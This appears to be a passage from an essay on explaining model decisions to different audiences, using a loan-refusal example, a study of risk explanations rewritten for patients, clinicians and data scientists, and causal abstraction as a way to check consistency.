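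The shared theory has the same weaknesses as the attribution method, since another method might pick other inputs. Müller and colleagues also let the user limit how many inputs a rule may mention. With a limit of two, the applicant's rule would contain her debts and missed payments, which contributed most to her score. It would omit her postcode, although she would have got the loan with an unflagged postcode. A limit that keeps the applicant's letter short would also hide evidence from the auditor. It would be safer to shorten the letter without limiting the rules in the theory.

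Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, suggests a fuller kind of record, in which each claim comes with its sources, assumptions and limitations, and the question, audience and context guide what people are told. The engineer might record alongside her patching result that she used a single contrasting application and had not looked for backup components. The applicant's letter could leave this out, but the auditor could still find it. Zhong has not tested the framework on users and says that describing an explanation in this way doesn't establish that it is faithful or that anyone understands it. Zhong also notes that different methods draw on different evidence and answer different questions. A record with only attribution scores therefore can't serve every audience, however well it documents them.

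### What patients, clinicians and data scientists received

Musicco and colleagues studied what happens when programs rewrite fixed evidence. Their system keeps the attribution scores for a patient's predicted risk on an "explanation card" that is the same for every audience. The predictions come from a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so the experiment doesn't involve the internals of a neural network.

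Musicco and colleagues checked how well each text agreed with the card. A language model read the texts and produced the figures below, where 1 means complete agreement.

| Audience | Values of the inputs | Direction of each effect | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Data scientists | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Patients | 0.000 | 0.698 | 0.789 |

The texts for patients deliberately leave out the numbers and change the order of the factors. Factors that a patient could change, such as body mass index, moved up by 0.62 places on average, and the others moved down by 0.31. A patient who reads about her weight first may reasonably take it to be the main reason for the prediction, when the list is meant to show which factors she could change.

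The loss of direction is more serious, because a patient needs to know whether a factor raised or lowered her predicted risk. The score of 0.698 doesn't distinguish texts that reversed an effect from texts that were vague about it. Two language models given only a prompt to write for patients scored 0.991 and 0.992 for direction, so plain language doesn't explain the loss.

Readers may not notice the loss. Five lay people rated their understanding of the factors behind the prediction at 4.2 out of 5 on average, but gave only 3.0 for whether the explanation increased their trust. Five clinicians gave 4.7 and 4.1 on the same questions. Ratings from such small groups are only suggestive, and neither group rated a competing system. Instead, three language models compared the system's texts with the alternatives. They easily identified the audience for each text, so the system clearly adapts its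 writing. They also preferred its texts for both patients and clinicians, even though the patient texts had lost some of the evidence.

### What has to stay the same

If the bank writes separate accounts for its applicant, engineer, auditor and supervisor, it can vary their length, order and vocabulary. Several things should not vary:

- The network and the case. If the bank retrains the network after writing to the applicant, the auditor's report on the new version can't confirm what the letter told her.
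- The direction of every effect mentioned. A letter may omit how much the missed payments added, but it can't imply that they helped.
- The contrast class, unless each account states its own. Otherwise a letter that blames missed payments and a report that blames debts will seem to conflict, although each may be right for its own comparison group.
- The strength of the evidence. A correlation in the record mustn't become a cause in the letter.
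- The meaning of shared words. Sanchez and Yu give the example of "bias", which a statistician may take to mean a systematic error and a regulator may take to mean discrimination.

Causal abstraction adds a way to check the accounts against the network. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several into one, and merging some of a variable's values. They give an example in which merging values goes too far and the simplified model predicts incorrectly. The bank could treat each account as a small model, work out what it predicts if something about the applicant changes, and run the network to check that prediction.

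Suppose one letter says that the refusal depended only on whether she had debts. This treats all debts above zero alike, so it implies that reducing hers from €30,000 to €22,500 would make no difference, but the network would accept her after that reduction. Another letter says that only her debts and missed payments mattered. This implies that she would be refused whatever her postcode, but with an unflagged postcode her score would be 0.18 and the bank would lend her the money.
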